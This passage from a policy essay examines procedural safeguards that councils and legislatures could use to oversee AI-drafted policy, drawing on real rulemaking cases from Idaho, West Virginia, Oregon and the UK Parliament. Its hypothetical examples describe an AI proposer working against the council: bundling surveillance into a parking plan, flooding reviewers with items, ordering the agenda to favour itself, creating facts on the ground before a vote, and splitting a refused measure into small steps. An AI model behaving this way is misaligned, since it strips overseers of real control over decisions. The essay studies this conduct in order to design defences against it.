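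For US agencies, the legal risk comes mainly from the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires reasoned decisions and lets courts overturn rules made without them. Former federal officials warned in August 2026 that courts might overturn actions associated with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which excerpts a Bloomberg report. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses an AI tool to judge whether each public comment supports or opposes a proposed rule, and the Transportation Department plans to have AI sort comments by subject and sentiment. If nobody can explain how the system reached its conclusions, an agency may struggle to show that it considered the comments properly. A department that also wants a complete draft rule in 30 days would face the same difficulty, perhaps to a greater degree.

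The threat of a legal challenge is weaker than it looks. The law professor Bridget Dooling argues that people can't challenge a rule over an agency's improper use of AI unless they know the agency used it. Agencies don't say which rules AI helped to write, and readers often can't tell from the text. Courts also apply a presumption of regularity, meaning they assume officials did their jobs properly unless there is evidence otherwise. Dooling concludes that this presumption was perhaps acceptable when agencies could be assumed to control the writing of their own rules, but that AI completely undermines that assumption (Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026).

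In the example's terms, if an agency would lose 5 from a court defeat but challengers discover the AI's role only one time in ten, its expected loss is 0.5, too little to outweigh a gain of 1. Requiring agencies to disclose AI drafting and keep the chat sessions would make discovery more likely, though an official could still leave a session out.

But challengers don't always need to know who wrote a rule. In Kingsland, a conservation group noticed the missing public hearing months before anyone outside city hall learned of ChatGPT's role. A court can also reject a rule for relying on a nonexistent study, whether a person or a chatbot invented it. The risk of lawsuits therefore gives agencies a stronger reason to check an AI system's output than to admit using it.

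Mistakes can be expensive to correct even when nobody sues. Canada introduced its Phoenix pay software partly to save about C$70 million a year. In 2018 a Senate committee reported that the unplanned costs could reach C$2.2 billion by 2023, more than 30 years of the expected savings. AI didn't draft that policy, but the project shows that fixing mistakes can cost a government far more than it hoped to save.

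Such costs still don't reliably protect review, because they are uncertain and usually arrive late. If skipping review is worth 1 to the government and makes a serious mistake 10 percentage points more likely, the mistake has to cost the government more than 10 to make review worthwhile. If half the cost falls on families who lose their benefits, the total has to exceed 20. The official who skipped the review may also have left before the costs arrive. In a related argument, Amodei says that AI companies should pay for harm they cause through carelessness, but that this liability won't ensure safety without regulation. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

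### Which safeguards would go first

Competition puts the most pressure on safeguards that slow a government down. It does the most damage where officials can drop a safeguard unnoticed, because then neither voters nor a treaty partner will object. Nobody has measured how the five safeguards compare, so the table's order, from most to least likely to survive, is a judgment. Cooling-off periods appear twice because a three-day wait and a 60-day wait face very different pressure.

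| Safeguard | Delay before the policy starts | Can officials drop it unnoticed? | Can one government keep it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itemized vote | Hours | Rarely, if votes are public | Yes |
| Sunset clause | None | Rarely, since the date is in the text | Usually |
| Three-day reading time | Three days | Rarely, if someone checks the dates | Yes |
| Cumulative-effect review | Days, or longer above the threshold | Easily, by leaving changes out of the ledger | Only for effects within its borders |
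| 60-day wait | 60 days for every change | Sometimes, until an auditor checks the dates | Not for long, if speed matters |
| Reversibility requirement | Months, if it requires a trial | Very easily, by cutting the backup staff | With difficulty |

An itemized vote puts a government at almost no disadvantage against its rivals. A sunset clause doesn't delay a policy, but companies that plan far ahead may prefer a rival government that offers permanent rules.

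Cumulative-effect review could be cheap if a clerk keeps the ledger up to date. But few people will notice a missing entry, and officials can abolish the review without a public vote, as they did with much of federal environmental review. A single government also can't control the total harm when it crosses borders. If two counties draw on the same aquifer and one limits its data centers, the other may use the water saved.

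Officials who want to drop a 60-day wait can often do so openly by declaring a rival's lead an emergency. They may not need to declare one, since many major federal rules have taken effect too early without any claimed exception. The dates of those rules were public, though, so a rival or a newspaper could have checked them.

Reversibility is easier to lose because it depends on resources that look wasteful when nothing goes wrong. Keeping ten experienced caseworkers in case a benefits office's software fails costs more, and a mayor comparing budgets will see their salaries but not what they protect. The city can cut these positions one at a time while the policy remains formally reversible, and the council may not discover that it can't reverse the policy in practice until it tries.

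## Combining the safeguards in one procedure

A city that adopts all five safeguards has to fit them into the same council meetings. Separate votes and sunset clauses both add decisions, so a council that splits its policies into many votes and lets them expire often may run out of time to think about any of them. Some combinations help, though. If an office has shown that it can undo a change in an afternoon, the council can safely shorten the wait before the change starts. Cumulative-effect review also works better with separate votes, because a later council couldn't learn from a ledger entry reading only "transit plan approved" that the plan gave the police a database.

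### Idaho's expiring rulebook

For almost thirty years, every state regulation in Idaho expired each July 1 unless the legislature extended it. Legislators reviewed about 200 new rules a year, but they had no time to reexamine the whole code, so they renewed it in a single bill at the end of each session. The Idaho Governor's Office's *Idaho administrative rules republished* (2019) calls this the "going-home" bill.

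In April 2019, Idaho House Republicans amended the bill to give themselves more say over new rules, some of which needed only one chamber's approval. The Senate, which had already refused to take up the idea that session, unanimously rejected the amended bill (Boise State Public Radio's *House Republicans Demand A Bigger Say In Idaho Rule Making Process*, 2019). The legislature then adjourned without renewing any rules, so 736 chapters, totaling more than 8,000 pages, were due to lapse, and the governor could choose which to keep (Boise State Public Radio's *Legislative Inaction Means Idaho Governor Brad Little Can Renew Or Toss Thousands*, 2019). Agencies held more than 40 public meetings and reissued the chosen rules as temporary ones.

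The sunset clause was supposed to make legislators review each rule. Because it required far more decisions than they could make, they bundled the renewals into one bill, which attracted a rider. When the bill failed, the executive branch decided which of its own rules would survive.

In 2023 Idaho ended the annual expiry of its administrative rules. Representative Mike Moyle originally proposed that rules expire every eight years on a staggered schedule, which was expected to take fewer staff hours, according to the Idaho Legislature's *Statement of Purpose* (2023). The law now in force, the Idaho Legislature's *Periodic review of administrative rules*, keeps the eight-year schedule but requires only a review. The agency reports whether each chapter is still necessary, and the chapter stays in force if legislators take no action.

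### How many decisions a council can make

Suppose a council has twelve members who can each spend 1,000 hours a year on AI-drafted policy, and each item takes 12 hours of their combined time. Every member could spend an hour on each item, or two members could check the text closely for four hours each while the other ten spend 24 minutes each. Either way, the council can make 1,000 decisions a year.

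With a five-year sunset clause and evenly spread expiry dates, a fifth of the items in force come up for renewal every year. If *N* items are in force, the council has room for 1,000 − *N*/5 new ones each year. The last column of the table assumes that each proposal splits into four items.

| Items in force | Renewals a year | Room for new items | New proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 250 |
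| 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 200 |
| 3,000 | 600 | 400 | 100 |
| 4,000 | 800 | 200 | 50 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

At 5,000 items, renewals take all the council's time. A council that started with no AI-drafted policy and approved 1,000 items a year would reach that total in five years. If the council ended 21 percent of items at renewal, the share that Baugus and Bose found in eleven states, and approved every new item, the total would settle at about 4,130. The council would then have time for about 174 new items a year.

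These figures leave no time for cumulative reviews, rollback drills or emergencies. If the council reserves a fifth of its hours for them, it can make only 800 decisions a year. With 3,000 items in force, renewals still take 600 of those, leaving 200 for new items instead of 400.

The council could raise the ceiling to 10,000 items by doubling the term to ten years, but bad policies would then last longer. It could also spend only six hours on each renewal, which at 3,000 items would leave time for 700 new ones. West Virginia similarly simplifies renewals. Most of its new regulations expire after about five years, and an agency that renews one unchanged can skip the public comment period (West Virginia Legislature's *Sunset provision in rules*). This saves time, but an unchanged policy can still do new harm, and the people it harms are the most likely to say so in a comment. Good AI checkers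 might also cut the hours per item, if the council has tested what they miss.

The easiest way around the limit is to count several items as one. In West Virginia, the legislature's staff draft a separate bill to authorize each regulation, but legislators may combine the bills for a single department (West Virginia Legislature's *Submission of legislative rules to Legislature*). In February 2026 the House of Delegates authorized the Department of Administration's rules by 93 votes to 0 (West Virginia House of Delegates' *Authorizing Department of Administration to promulgate legislative rules*, 2026). A single vote on all the department's rules can't show whether the delegates examined each one and approved of it.

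### One proposal from draft to expiry

Suppose an AI system drafts a parking plan for the city that arrives as three items: cameras would show drivers where spaces are free, prices would rise when streets are busy, and software would issue fines without an officer checking them.

On a date the council has chosen, the clerk publishes the final text and records its digital fingerprint. A member reading the camera item finds that it also gives the police every license plate number the cameras record, and asks for a separate vote on that. The plan now has four items and will take 48 hours of the council's time.

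The item still bundles collecting license plates with finding parking spaces. Sensors buried in the road could count free spaces without reading any plates, but the AI system chose cameras. No council member asked why, because a camera looks like an ordinary part of a parking plan. The council could have caught this by asking for a version of the item that collects no plates.

The next step is the reversibility check. The parking office loads last month's prices back into the payment machines while the clerk watches. This takes an afternoon, so the council cuts the wait for new prices from 60 days to 14. Returning to the current way of checking fines would require the eight officers who now do it, and nobody can test the return until the software is running. The council therefore limits this item to a one-year trial in one district, keeps all eight officers, and requires a two-thirds vote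 before the city eliminates their jobs. The cameras can be taken down, but copied images are hard to get back, so the council requires the city to delete all images after 24 hours.

The council votes on the cameras first, because police access depends on them. Before the vote on access, the clerk reads out the ledger, which shows that the police can already search bus records and room bookings. A third database would do more harm than good, and members reject police access 8-4. The other three items pass, and the amended plan then wins the final vote against today's rules.

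During the wait, the parking office may not sign a camera contract or reassign an officer. But three of the eight officers retire that spring, and the office doesn't replace them, which the ban allows. When the trial ends, the council faces a fait accompli, because the city has only five officers and can't return to checking every fine without hiring. The council could have prevented this by requiring eight filled positions instead of forbidding reassignments, provided someone counted them every month.

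The clerk enters each item in the ledger separately, with the AI system's forecast of four wrong fines per thousand and the steps needed to undo the item. The clerk also records the refused item. Two years later, the AI system proposes that the parking office search its plate records for stolen cars when the police ask, then for missing children, then for people with unpaid fines. The council could well approve these small steps. If it counts the databases the police can search, the count stays the same because the parking office does the searching. A clerk who finds the earlier refusal can at least warn members that the proposals together amount to what they refused.

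Each item expires after five years except the deletion rule, which lasts as long as the cameras do. West Virginia's secretary of state warns an agency and a legislative committee 18 months before a rule expires, and the agency then has 60 days to ask for renewal. The city could copy the warning but let any council member ask for renewal.

### Limiting the number of proposals

This procedure protects the city only while the council has 48 hours to spend on a parking plan. A proposer that can draft a thousand plans a year can leave the council too little time for each one, so the council may need to limit how many it accepts.

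The National Institutes of Health, which funds much of America's medical research, set such a limit because it found evidence that AI tools had let individual researchers submit more than 40 applications in a single round (NIH, 2025). It now accepts at most six applications per researcher a year and expects the limit to affect relatively few people.

Many American legislatures limit how many bills each member can introduce. California's Assembly cut its limit to 35 per two-year session in December 2024 (Micheli, 2024). A 2026 Oregon bill came closer to what a city would need, because it also covered the executive branch. Oregon legislators had introduced more than 3,400 bills in 2025. The bill would have limited each legislator to 25 in a long session, and the governor and state agencies to 200 altogether, apart from budget bills. Opponents objected that this would entrench the majority party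 (Columbia Gorge News, 2026). One of them, Representative Paul Evans, had filed more than 300 bills the year before. He said he never expected them all to pass, but that a written text helped people work out what they could accept. The Oregon bill died in committee without a vote, according to the Salem Reporter.

A limit on the number of proposals also encourages bundling. In a survey from the 1990s, the National Conference of State Legislatures' *Bills and Bill Processing* warned that limits may produce broad "Christmas tree" bills in place of narrow ones. Colorado allows its legislators five bills a year, and Pelegrin, in *Single Subject Requirement Prevents a Multitude of Evils*, imagines a member with eight problems to solve who is tempted to combine a few. Colorado's single-subject rule restricts such combinations. If a city council can handle 400 items and limits the AI system to 100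 proposals, the system can put ten items in each and send 1,000. The city could avoid this by limiting the number of items instead.

A limit can easily fail, as one did in Britain's House of Commons. In 2012 the House permanently limited members to five electronic questions a day when seeking written information from ministers. Some members complained, and the limit soon rose to 20. It never covered questions on paper or those sent during recesses. By late 2025, members were asking 604 written questions per sitting day, 64 percent more than before the limit existed, according to the Hansard Society's *Written Parliamentary Questions* (2026). In the summer recess of 2026 they sent almost 6,500, over half of them from seven members (Self, *Government backs overhaul of written parliamentary questions*, 2026). The government now supports closing the recess loophole.

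AI may explain some of the increase, though the Hansard Society lists it among seven possible causes and can't say how much each contributed. Ireland has a similar problem. *AI creating Dáil 'bottleneck' due to surge in parliamentary questions being asked* (Burne, 2026) reported more than 41,000 questions by early June, up from 29,000 in the same period of 2025.

Answering questions also costs money. The House of Commons Procedure Committee's *Procedure Committee proposes overhaul of the Written Parliamentary Questions system* (2026) put the average cost at £219 per question and the total for 2025 at £17.7 million. But members use these questions to check on the government, and one Conservative accused the government of "hiding from parliamentary scrutiny" by supporting a new limit. That objection has some force, since members outside the governing party ask nearly four times as many questions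 on average. A council should therefore limit what the proposer can send without limiting what members can ask about it.

### When review time runs out

Suppose the AI system sends 1,000 new items anyway, and the council has time to review 400. If unreviewed items take effect automatically, 600 policies become law unread. The proposer gains much less by sending too many items if the unreviewed ones fail automatically. The council also has to choose which 400 to review, because otherwise the proposer could put the item it is trying to get passed at the front.

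Until 2023, a new Idaho regulation that imposed no fee took effect at the end of the legislative session unless legislators rejected it. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 206* (2023) reversed this default, so such a regulation now expires at the end of the session unless both chambers approve it. West Virginia's agencies likewise generally cannot issue this kind of rule without going through the legislature (West Virginia Legislature's *West Virginia Code §29A-3*).

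Idaho left a large exception. The governor can let a temporary rule take effect before legislators have seen it if doing so would protect the public, meet certain legal deadlines or confer a benefit, and almost any rule benefits somebody. A temporary rule can last until the end of the next regular session, so one issued just after a session could be in force for most of a year before legislators decide, and by then people may depend on it. A city should let rules take effect early only in emergencies.

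Refusal by default also helps anyone who wants to stop a proposal without voting against it. A member who dislikes the lead pipe replacement could keep asking for more information until time ran out. Letting a majority of the council demand a vote would prevent this. It wouldn't help a good proposal that the council never got to, so the proposer should be able to resubmit it. Idaho seems to handle this sensibly. An agency there generally can't reissue a rule that legislators rejected, but the ban doesn't appear to cover a rule that merely expired.

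### Banning action before approval

The rule that kept the parking office from signing contracts has precedents, though none fits exactly. One is the EU's waiting period for public contracts. Another comes from West Virginia, where, once the legislature has disapproved a rule, an agency may not issue a directive or "take other action to implement the rule" without new authorization. That stops an agency from carrying out a rejected policy under another name, but the ban begins only after the rejection. A city's ban should begin earlier, when the clerk publishes the proposal.

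The ban also needs a remedy for violations. A fine might not deter the proposer in the dispatch example, which got 10 by shutting down the old system before the vote. The council could reject the proposal and make the proposer pay to restore the old system, but the city would have poor emergency service in the meantime. A much better remedy would be to let a reviewer change the proposal from 10 to 4.

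### Amendments and rival drafts

Reviewers who can amend a draft or commission a rival one can choose something the proposer hasn't offered, which a veto alone doesn't allow. In the dispatch example, a reviewer with either right can get 4, exactly what they want, even if the old system is already gone.

The right has an effect even when nobody uses it. Suppose the work of preparing and checking a rival draft is as bad for the reviewer as an outcome 1 away from their ideal. They will then refuse any offer above 5, because their own draft would be better. The proposer does best by offering 5 and gains nothing by shutting down the old system. If the work is as bad as a distance of 3, the proposer can offer 7. At 4 or more, the right no longer improves on a veto while the old system is still running, and the proposer can get 8 as before. AI makes the drafting easy, but the reviewer still has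 to find out whether the draft would work.

West Virginia's legislature has both rights. It can authorize a rule with its own amendments and direct an agency to issue a rule the agency never proposed. Idaho's 2023 law lets legislators reject part of a rule but not rewrite it during that review. In the city with the night buses, Idaho's version would let the council refuse to share passengers' location records. Under West Virginia's, the council could also order the buses if the transit agency left them out of its next plan.

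A group can't use these rights as simply as one person can. In Ali and colleagues' example, any of the three voters could defeat w by proposing a return to z. But each of the four policies loses to another by majority vote, so somebody could always propose a change that wins. Whoever makes the last proposal then has much of the power that the AI system had. The council could collect all the rival drafts before the first vote and choose the voting order by lot. The result still wouldn't always be fair, but the proposer couldn't plan on getting a particular result.

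Rival drafts also take up review time. If the council commissioned one for every tenth proposal, and each took as long to review as the original, its 400 items would cover about 91 original proposals instead of 100. That seems a small loss if the council commissions rival drafts for the proposals that matter most. It should get them from a different AI system, directed by someone who doesn't work for the proposer, and give that person the same records. Otherwise the rival to the parking plan might well include cameras too.
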